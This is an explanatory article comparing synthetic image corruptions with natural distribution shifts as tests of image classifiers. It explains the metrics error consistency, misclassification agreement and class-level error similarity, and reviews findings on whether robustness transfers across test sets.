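# Distorted images and natural images as tests of how vision models err

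## What is a distorted image, and what is a naturally shifted one?

Image classification is the task of giving an image one label, such as "chair" or "dragonfly", from a fixed list. A program that does this is called a classifier, and nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. Researchers score a classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled images that were not used to train it. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In practice, researchers use its validation set of 50,000 photographs as the test set.

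Those 50,000 photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so a high score on them shows only that a classifier handles similar photographs well. It may still fail on a foggy picture or a chair in an odd place. To find out, researchers test classifiers on images that differ from the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Some researchers use a computer to blur ordinary photographs or add noise to them, while others collect different photographs. Both groups study the mistakes to learn how often a classifier will fail in use and whether it fails as people do.

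"Distribution" has a definite meaning here. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, posit an unknown probability distribution $D$ over pairs of an image $x$ and its label $y$. The true error rate of a classifier $f$ is then

$$L_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) \neq y],$$

and the error rate on a test set is an estimate of it.

A distortion is a computed change to an existing photograph, such as noise, blur or filtering. In this notation it is a function $c$ applied to $x$, and the error rate becomes $P_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(c(x)) \neq y]$. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) calls such changes corruptions and averages a classifier's accuracy over a set of them. Many papers call the distorted images "synthetic", although they don't come from an image generator.

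A natural shift replaces $D$ with another distribution $D'$, because someone took or selected the photographs differently. The error rate becomes $L_{D'}(f)$, and no known function turns the old images into the new ones. Although anyone can read the code for $c$, Recht and colleagues concede that researchers typically lack a precise definition of either $D$ or $D'$.

### One chair, two tests

Suppose a tester applies a blur filter to a photograph of a chair in a dining room. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a wider neighbourhood gives a stronger blur. The chair, room, light and camera position stay the same, so the correct label is still "chair". If a classifier labels the original correctly but calls the blurred copy a crate, the blur caused the mistake, because nothing else changed. The tester can also raise the strength setting, or severity,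 step by step to find where the classifier's answer changes.

The label on a distorted image may be wrong, because the program copies it from the original and nobody checks whether a person could still find a chair in the result. At a high enough severity there may be nothing left to recognise, and then we learn little about the classifier from a wrong answer.

A naturally shifted image is a different photograph with the same label, such as one of a chair lying on its side on a bathroom floor. Almost everything else has changed: the make of the chair, the side facing the camera, the tiles behind it, the lamp and the phone that took the picture. If the classifier answers "toilet seat", the cause might be the overturned pose, the tiles or an unusual chair design. We can't tell which, because we have no picture of the same chair upright in a dining room and no setting that adjusts how strong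 the change is.

Recht and colleagues contrast their new photographs with earlier tests that added noise or artificial snow to existing images. Those changes were visible and well defined. It is unclear which properties of the new photographs make the difference, but the researchers' candidates include object size and unusual poses.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that distorted images also take less work to assemble, because their labels already exist, while a natural set requires someone to find and label new images. This is a large part of why distorted images so often stand in for natural ones.

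### How ImageNet-C produces its distortions

The standard set of distorted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the ImageNet validation photographs. It has 15 types of distortion in four groups, and most of the types imitate something that happens to real pictures.

| Group | Distortions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
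| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus; a frosted window; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall; ice crystals on the lens; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions; local stretching and contraction; enlargement of a low-resolution image; lossy compression |

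Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all. Some types also vary from image to image at the same severity. For fog, an algorithm draws a new cloud for each photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these distortions, because the test is meant to show how a classifier handles distortions it was not trained on. They also supply one extra type per group for experimentation, which would explain why some later papers count 19 types.

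The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image meant to show only Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore tested two versions of most distortions, one from the published files and one computed afresh in memory.

### How the natural test sets came about

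ImageNetV2 is the mildest departure from ImageNet. Recht and colleagues tried to repeat the original procedure step by step. They took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 candidates for a class and picked those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who picked it, which roughly measures how obvious the object is.

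The team made three sets of 10,000 images from this pool, with ten images per class. One approximates the selection frequencies of the original validation set, another takes images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the last takes the most frequently picked images of each class. Their average frequencies are 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93, against 0.71 for the original photographs. So sets with correct labels from the same website can still differ in how clearly they show their objects. Selection frequency is also a noisy measure, because each image received only about ten votes and can score high by chance. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) cites a later analysis which found that this noise had biased the set.

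ObjectNet departs much further. Photographs posted online tend to show chairs upright and in rooms where chairs belong, and a classifier can come to rely on that. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), camera angle (one of three) and object rotation (one of 50) chosen at random. The worker's phone named the object in words, without an example picture, and showed an animated box turning into the desired pose, which the worker then matched with the real object. Of 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, the team kept 50,000 after checking each by hand. They cover 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

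The overturned chair in the bathroom is a typical ObjectNet picture. Natural images can still be varied systematically. The team set room, angle and rotation at random and recorded them for every image, but their control was incomplete. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, some classes still go with particular colours, and each worker used whatever chair was in the house.

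ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs selected because ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, misclassified them. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They then capped each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at 15 appearances and picked clear images by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the filter, to 1,452 after the cap and to 80 in the final set.

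This procedure selects images so that the filtering networks get essentially all of them wrong, which makes their failure rate on ImageNet-A a result of the selection. The cap also reduces the share of the most common confusions, so the spread of wrong labels partly reflects choices made by the people who assembled the dataset. Comparisons of wrong labels across test sets need to account for this.

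Adjacent video frames are the natural shift that comes closest to a distortion. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked a random "anchor" frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side, a span of about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators compared 71,660 pairs of frames. They discarded a neighbour if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one of the two. What remained was 57,897 images in 3,139 groups that look nearly identical to a person. The score is strict: a classifier gets credit for a video only if it labels every frame in the group correctly. Write $S_i$ for the accepted frames within $k$ steps of the anchor in video $i$, and $y_i$ for the correct label. The accuracy over $N$ videos is then the share of videos without a single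 mistake:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}k} = \frac{\left|\{\, i : f(b) = y_i \text{ for every } b \in S_i \,\}\right|}{N}.$$

Paired video frames show the same scene and share a label, like an image and its distorted copy. But no setting controls how much the frames differ, and nobody can be sure why they differ. The object may have turned slightly, or video compression may have altered the image.

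### Borderline cases

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set relies "only on unmodified images", and synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. This distinction depends on how an image was made, so two pictures that look alike can be classified differently.

For example, blur from a shaky camera is natural, while blur that a program adds to a sharp photograph is synthetic, even if no viewer could tell them apart. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduces a set of naturally blurred photographs called Real Blurry Images. These photographs usually have no sharp version of the same moment, so researchers can't compare a model's results on sharp and blurred versions as easily as they can with synthetic blur.

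Rotation can also be either synthetic or natural. A program that rotates a picture by 30 degrees turns the floor and walls along with the chair, and Laugros and colleagues count this as synthetic. A worker who tips over a real chair for ObjectNet leaves the room upright and may expose the underside of the seat.

Art is harder to classify. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons and paintings, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Nobody altered these images for the test, so they count as natural, and Laugros and colleagues list both sets that way. However, ImageNet's original annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so the difference between these sets and ImageNet results from a deliberate selection rule. A stricter definition that limits "natural shift" to unaltered photographs would leave a pencil sketch in neither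 category. Stylised images are easier to classify. They are synthetic, because an algorithm makes them by repainting an ImageNet photograph in the textures of another picture.

The words "specifically to test robustness" also matter, because without them hardly any digital photograph would count as natural. Nearly all have been resized or compressed at some point. Some Flickr users also put a sepia filter on their photographs before uploading them. These pictures still count as natural, because the photographers chose the filter and the pictures reached the test set by ordinary selection.

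The rule is workable, and the test sets it sorts are still in use. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), for example, evaluates models on ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But the rule doesn't indicate how hard an image is or how far it lies from the training data. A faint computed blur may be a smaller change than a new photograph of the same class, and a heavy blur may be a much larger one.

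### Three levels of comparison

The coarsest comparison is of error rates: how often does each system fail? Even this needs some bookkeeping on distorted images, because fog at severity 5 may be much harder than brightness at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a classifier's error rates $E^f_{s,c}$ for distortion $c$ over the five severities $s$, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

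$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean over the 15 types is the classifier's summary score.

Two classifiers with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. If each fails on 20 of the same 100 pictures of chairs, they may fail on the same 20 or on two sets with no picture in common. A finer comparison therefore looks at which images each system gets wrong. This requires both systems to see the same images, as people and models do in the model-vs-human data set of distorted pictures.

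The most detailed way to compare classifiers' errors is to compare the wrong labels they give. Two classifiers may both misclassify the chair in the bathroom, one as "toilet seat" and the other as "crate". The image is hard for both, but they make different errors. If both answer "toilet seat", the same cue from the tiles may have misled them, though one image isn't enough to establish that.

A system's error pattern consists of which images it gets wrong and which wrong labels it gives them. Errors on distorted and natural images can't be matched picture by picture, because the natural photographs have no counterparts among the blurred ones. Researchers can instead measure how far two systems agree on blurred images, measure it again on natural ones, and compare the two figures. They can also check whether each class, such as chairs, gets the same wrong labels in both.

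## How is the similarity of two systems' errors measured?

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can get different images wrong and give different wrong labels. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes bears for books. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them, although most people would trust one more than the other.

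Researchers use three scores to compare errors more closely. Error consistency (EC) measures whether two systems fail on the same images, misclassification agreement (MA) measures whether they give the same wrong label to an image, and class-level error similarity (CLES) measures whether they confuse the same classes. Researchers can compute all three from the systems' answers alone, which makes the scores easy to apply to people. Comparing a person's internal states with a network's requires recording brain activity.

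### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced EC to find out whether two decision makers, such as a person and a neural network, use the same strategy. Both must label the same $N$ images. Let $N_+$ be the number of images that both systems, A and B, label correctly, and $N_-$ the number that both label incorrectly. Their observed agreement is

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{N_+ + N_-}{N}.$$

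This number means little by itself, because accurate systems often agree by chance. If two systems are each right on 95% of images and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, they still agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the images. In general, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two accuracies, unrelated systems are both right with probability $p_A p_B$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. Their expected agreement is the sum:

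$$p_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

EC is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that perfect agreement could add to chance. Statisticians call this formula Cohen's kappa:

$$\mathrm{EC} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{obs}} - p_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the systems succeed and fail on exactly the same images. A score of 0 means that they agree only as often as unrelated systems would, and a negative score means that they agree less often.

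Suppose A and B label 1,000 images with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The observed agreement is $(620+120)/1000 = 0.74$. The expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$, so EC is $0.12/0.38$, or about 0.32.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, rewrite the same score in terms of $r$, the share of images that both systems get right:

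$$\mathrm{EC} = \frac{2\,(r - p_A p_B)}{p_A + p_B - 2 p_A p_B}.$$

This form makes it easier to see why EC is positive. A and B are both right on 620 images, 60 more than the 560 that unrelated systems with the same accuracies would both get right.

Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient to show one. The sorting methods Quicksort and Mergesort always return the same result by different steps, and two vision systems might likewise make the same errors for different reasons. The researchers also infer from an EC of zero that two systems use different strategies. This inference is safe only if both systems make a fair number of both errors and correct responses, and the researchers ask for test images that meet this condition. They also recommend shuffling the images separately for each participant. If everyone saw the images in the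 same order, tired participants might all make mistakes near the end, which would raise EC for a reason unrelated to vision.

### Misclassification agreement

EC depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. The 120 images that both systems mislabel count as agreement, even if A calls all of them crates and B calls none of them that.

Xu and colleagues liken comparing two systems' errors to comparing two students' wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam. If the students keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous. Similarly, if two systems both answer "table" for a photograph of a chair beside a table, the reason may be that the photograph is ambiguous.

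MA therefore uses only the joint errors, which are the $N_-$ images that both systems mislabel. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of joint errors that A labels as class $i$ and B as class $j$, and let $C$ be the number of classes. The systems give the same wrong label on the share

$$q_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{C} M_{ii}.$$

Some of these matches are also due to chance, especially if both systems overuse a label. Let $u_i$ be the share of joint errors that A labels as class $i$, and $v_i$ the share that B does. Then

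$$q_{\mathrm{exp}} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} u_i v_i, \qquad \mathrm{MA} = \frac{q_{\mathrm{obs}} - q_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - q_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Suppose A and B give the same wrong label on 60 of their 120 joint errors, and chance agreement is 0.10. MA is $(0.50-0.10)/0.90$, or about 0.44. If they match on only 12 of the 120, the observed agreement is also 0.10, so MA is 0. EC is about 0.32 in both cases, because each system still misclassifies the same images.

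A high MA doesn't prove that two systems respond to the same details of individual images. If both label every misread chair a crate and every misread lynx a cat, MA is 1, even though the systems may share only a tendency to confuse those classes. MA is also uninformative when there are only two classes, because two systems that are both wrong about an image must give it the same label.

### Class-level error similarity

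EC and MA both require the two systems to label the same images. CLES doesn't, because it compares how often each system confuses one class with another. Let $F^g_{ij}$ be the number of images of class $i$ that system $g$ wrongly labels as class $j$, where $g$ is A or B. CLES leaves out correct answers by setting $F^g_{ii} = 0$, since a large number of them would make any two accurate systems look similar. System $g$ therefore makes $n^g_i = \sum_j F^g_{ij}$ errors on class $i$.

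For each true class, Xu and colleagues turn these counts into an estimated distribution of wrong labels:

$$\hat{\pi}^g_{ij} = \frac{F^g_{ij} + 0.5}{n^g_i + 0.5\,C}.$$

The added 0.5 is a Dirichlet prior, which has the same effect as counting half an extra error for every possible label. It keeps a class with only two or three errors from producing an extreme estimate.

They then measure the distance between A's distribution $P$ and B's distribution $Q$ for the class with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $R = (P+Q)/2$ is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

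$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{R_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{R_j}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The class-level error distance (CLED) is a weighted average of these divergences, in which classes with more errors count for more:

$$\mathrm{CLED} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} w_i\,\mathrm{JSD}(\hat{\pi}^A_i, \hat{\pi}^B_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{n^A_i + n^B_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}(n^A_k + n^B_k)}, \qquad \mathrm{CLES} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CLED}}.$$

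These weights follow the paper's appendix. Its main text uses the raw counts $n^A_i + n^B_i$, which would make the distance grow with the number of errors. A and B make 500 errors in total, so an average divergence of 0.1 would become a distance of 50. With the normalised weights, CLES can't fall below about 0.59, so a value of 0.8 indicates less similarity than it would on a scale starting at 0.

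The prior can also hide real differences. Suppose A and B each mislabel ten chairs. A answers "crate" eight times and "toilet seat" twice, and B does the reverse. Without the prior, the divergence is 0.19. With 16 possible labels, the prior adds eight imaginary errors to each system's ten, and the divergence falls to 0.10. With 200 labels, it adds 100, and the divergence falls to 0.02. ImageNet-A has 200 classes and averages fewer than 40 photographs per class, so a CLES from that set isn't directly comparable with one from a 16-class test.

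Because CLES needs no shared images, a researcher can use it to compare one system's wrong labels on blurred chairs with its wrong labels on ordinary photographs of chairs. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses CLED in a similar way, to compare people's mistakes across types and strengths of distortion. But CLES leaves out which images each system mislabels, so two systems can have a CLES of 1 without failing on any of the same images. Geirhos and colleagues criticise comparisons of pooled confusions for discarding this information.

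### Unequal accuracies cap error consistency

A is right on 100 more images than B, so the two must disagree on at least 100 images, even if A gets everything right that B does. Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement can therefore be at most $1 - |p_A - p_B|$, which is 0.90 here. The highest possible EC is $(0.90-0.62)/0.38$, or about 0.74. (It is a coincidence that the observed agreement in the example is also 0.74.)

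The cap falls quickly as the accuracies move apart. If a model labels 95% of some heavily distorted images correctly and a person only 35%, their EC can't exceed about 0.06. A low score in this case shows mainly that the model is more accurate, and we can't infer from it that different images are difficult for the two.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a system that is always right has an EC of 0 with any system that makes errors. In the rewritten formula, if $p_A = 1$, the share $r$ that both get right equals $p_B$, so the numerator is 0. The numerator is also 0 if one system is always wrong. If both systems are always right, EC is zero divided by zero.

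Greater accuracy can therefore lower a model's EC. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest average EC that any set of answers could reach against the participants in the model-vs-human data set. It is 0.674, and a model would need an accuracy of about 67% to reach it. This maximum is below 1 because no single set of answers can match participants who disagree with one another. The highest attainable EC falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

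Klein and colleagues offer a way to separate agreement from accuracy. In their model, B copies A's result (right or wrong) on a random share $p_{\mathrm{copy}}$ of the images and otherwise responds independently. If the two accuracies are equal, EC is exactly $p_{\mathrm{copy}}$. If they differ,

$$\mathrm{EC} = p_{\mathrm{copy}} \cdot \frac{1 - p_A^2 - (1-p_A)^2}{1 - p_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

For the worked example, this gives a copying share of 37.5%. If A copies B instead, the share is about 29%, although EC is still 0.32. This asymmetry is not a problem if the system being copied is right on exactly half the images, because the fraction then equals 1 whatever the other system's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people with several models of different accuracy on images that people get right about half the time.

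### The same systems can score differently on other images

If every possible image is a point in a space, a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. Xu and colleagues overlay the regions of two classifiers, A and B, on each other and on the correct labels. This gives four zones, in which both classifiers are right, only A is right, only B is right, or both are wrong. The classifiers necessarily give the same label where both are right, but their boundaries can run in completely different directions where both are wrong.

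A test set is a sample of points from this space. EC depends only on how many points fall in each zone, and MA depends on where points fall within the zone where both systems are wrong. A different test set can therefore change both scores even if no decision boundary moves.

The worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a tester adds either 1,000 easy photographs that both systems label correctly, or 1,000 copies so distorted that both systems mislabel every one and choose the same wrong label only 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

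| Test set | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | EC | MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 images | 620 | 180 | 80 | 120 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| With 1,000 easy images | 1,620 | 180 | 80 | 120 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| With 1,000 unrecognisable images | 620 | 180 | 80 | 1,120 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

With the unrecognisable images, EC more than doubles, to 0.72, and MA almost disappears. The increase in EC comes entirely from images that neither A nor B can recognise, so it does not show that they have similar strategies. EC is therefore misleading when systems get nearly everything wrong. In Xu and colleagues' data, most pairs with a high EC and a low MA came from heavily distorted images on which both systems had low accuracy.

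When few test images fall in the zones where only one system is right, observed agreement is high, but EC need not be, contrary to what Xu and colleagues expect. If almost all images fall in a single zone, expected agreement is also close to 1, so EC depends on the few images outside that zone and can be high, low or undefined. In the example, the unrecognisable images raise EC so much because the test set also contains 620 images that both systems get right.

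A difference in EC or MA between distorted and natural images isn't enough to show that A and B relate to each other differently on the two kinds of data. The natural set may contain more images near the boundaries where A and B disagree, or fewer images that both get wrong. It is safer to compare several pairs of systems on one test set and then check whether the order of the pairs changes on another.

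### How many images a reliable score needs

MA runs short of data sooner than EC because it uses only joint errors. The 1,000 images in the example yield only 120 joint errors. If two more accurate systems shared only ten, a single changed label could move MA by about 0.11, and with none, MA would be undefined. On the "colour" subset, where mean accuracy was 98%, Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.01 between EC and MA, compared with at least 0.36 on each of the 13 other model-vs-human subsets they used. In their 2026 study, they also call MA less informative on images that people recognise about as well as undistorted ones, because these produce few joint errors.

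EC is noisy even though it uses every image. Geirhos and colleagues simulated how high unrelated systems would score by chance, and they put confidence intervals around group averages. Several later studies reported EC without an interval. Klein and colleagues calculate intervals by bootstrapping. They draw $N$ images at random from the original $N$, allowing repeats, and recalculate EC from the two systems' results on those images. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values forms the interval.

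For planned studies, they simulate results with the copying model and measure how much EC varies. With a true EC of 0.5, the interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 images, roughly the gap between people and models in the model-vs-human study. The estimates also tend to be too low when there are few images and accuracy is very high or very low, because in some draws one system's responses are all correct or all wrong.

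Their rule of thumb is at least 1,000 images per system, with an accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. This conflicts slightly with their advice that people should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 50% makes EC easier to interpret across models, while 75% also keeps participants motivated. For A and B, a standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.38 with 1,000 images. With 160 images, as in the smallest model-vs-human conditions, it would be about 0.16 to 0.48.

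Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the published model-vs-human results, which compare 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered images. They repeated the whole calculation, including the averaging over participants, distortion strengths and distortion types, on 10,000 resampled versions of the data. The main finding, that people agree with one another more than models agree with people, held up. Many differences between models did not hold up, and every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

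However, the ranking was similar to the resampled rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The paper gives 88%, but that is the difference between the two shares. Checking whether intervals overlap is also a cautious way to test whether two models differ. All models labelled the same images, so a direct test of the difference could be more sensitive.

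The results for Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, are even weaker. A network trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, had the highest EC with people, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score doesn't store models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model and assumed an accuracy for each network. The exact width of these intervals is therefore uncertain, and even under the assumptions most favourable to the benchmark, they give only a lower bound on the noise.

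## Does coping with distortions predict coping with natural shifts?

A training method that helps a classifier recognise blurred and noisy pictures of chairs may not help it recognise an overturned chair in a bathroom. To test whether such gains carry over, researchers score many models on distorted and natural images and check whether the models that do well on one kind also do well on the other. Taori and colleagues found little connection in 2020. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong one for street scenes in bad weather. The two studies differ in their tasks, their images and whether they adjust for a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

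### Robustness as distinct from accuracy

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a high score on them may reflect only general skill. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second.

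Comparing the drops isn't enough either, because the usual drop depends on how accurate a model is. The team therefore estimates what to expect from an ordinary model. They take 78 standard models, which learned from ImageNet without any special method for improving robustness, and plot accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard set. They then fit a line to the points:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + b.$$

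Here $x$ is a model's standard accuracy, $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy the line predicts on the shifted set, and each shifted set has its own fitted $a$ and $b$. The logarithms stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 95% to 97% is a larger step on this scale than a rise from 55% to 57%.

Effective robustness is the accuracy that remains after subtracting this prediction. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted set, then

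$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 70% on the shifted set, and those with 90% reach 80%. The two models in the example then have an effective robustness of +5 and −4 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose someone made the 80% model by applying a robustness method to an ordinary model that scored 88% on the standard set and 78% on the shifted one. The method has lifted the model above the line, but it has also cost 3 points on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues measure this with relative robustness, which compares the treated model $f'$ with the untreated model $f$:

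$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A useful method should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive.

### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 settings. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet, though these add up to only 194. The settings include seven natural test sets, many distortions at five severities, and adversarial attacks, which compute a tiny change to an image's pixels to make a particular model fail.

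Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on most natural sets very well. Among standard models, a linear fit accounts for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. So a comparison of raw scores would mostly have shown which models were better overall.

The team then calculated how the non-standard models' effective robustness on distortions correlated with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none, was 0.24 for the average over distortions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

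The correlation may be weak partly because of noise. Nearly all the models have an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and an accuracy near 70% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point. Random error of this size pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.24.

Even so, large gains on distortions brought little improvement on ImageNetV2. An EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial images and a ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram pictures both have an accuracy of about 85.4% on ImageNet. The EfficientNet is 6.3 points better on distorted images, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the ResNeXt.

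An average over many distortions could hide a few that predict natural shifts well, so Taori and colleagues also correlated each distortion with each natural set. The table shows some of these correlations. "Single frames" and "frame groups" refer to ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of two sets of video frames in the study. Frame groups use the strict score, in which a group counts as a failure if the model mislabels any frame in it.

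| Effective robustness on | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single frames | Frame groups | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distortions, averaged | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness, published files | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, computed in memory | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur, published files | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise, published files | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
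| Fog, published files | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial attacks, averaged | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |

(The averages differ slightly from those in the paper's scatter plots, which give 0.24 for distortions and ImageNetV2.)

Brightness and blur predict performance on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet better than the average does, but no distortion predicts every natural shift. Models that cope unusually well with computed fog even tend to cope unusually badly with small changes between frames in a group.

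The two rows for brightness also differ a lot, although both test the same kind of distortion. The published images have light JPEG compression and a fixed crop as well, and this extra processing may partly explain why they predict natural shifts better. If so, the correlation of 0.56 isn't a result about brightness alone.

A correlation also doesn't show that training on a distortion will help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on brightness changes and found an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, hardly different from −0.36 without that training. In another of their examples, changes in colour saturation lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 12 points, but lowered that of a model trained on such changes by only 1 point. On video frames, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 19 points and the trained model's by 18.

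### Training methods that did transfer

Adversarial training does improve effective robustness on video. Developers compute small, damaging changes to the training images and teach the model to give the right label anyway. Models trained this way averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, the other video set. This makes some sense, since adjacent frames differ only slightly and the training makes a model less sensitive to slight changes. These models may also explain the negative correlation for fog, because they do worse on distortions that alter an image smoothly over large areas, such as reduced contrast.

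But the training also lowers accuracy in general. Among versions of ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The ordinary model was therefore more accurate, on average, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

The clearest success came from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which tests several methods on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The paper introduces DeepAugment, which takes a network that normally compresses or enlarges images, damages it at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, and then passes each training photograph through it. The result is still recognisable but has strange textures and colours. The paper also combines DeepAugment with AugMix, an existing method that applies random mixtures of simple operations such as shifting the image or reducing its number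 of tones.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| First trained on ImageNet-21K (10 times the labelled data) | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise added | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
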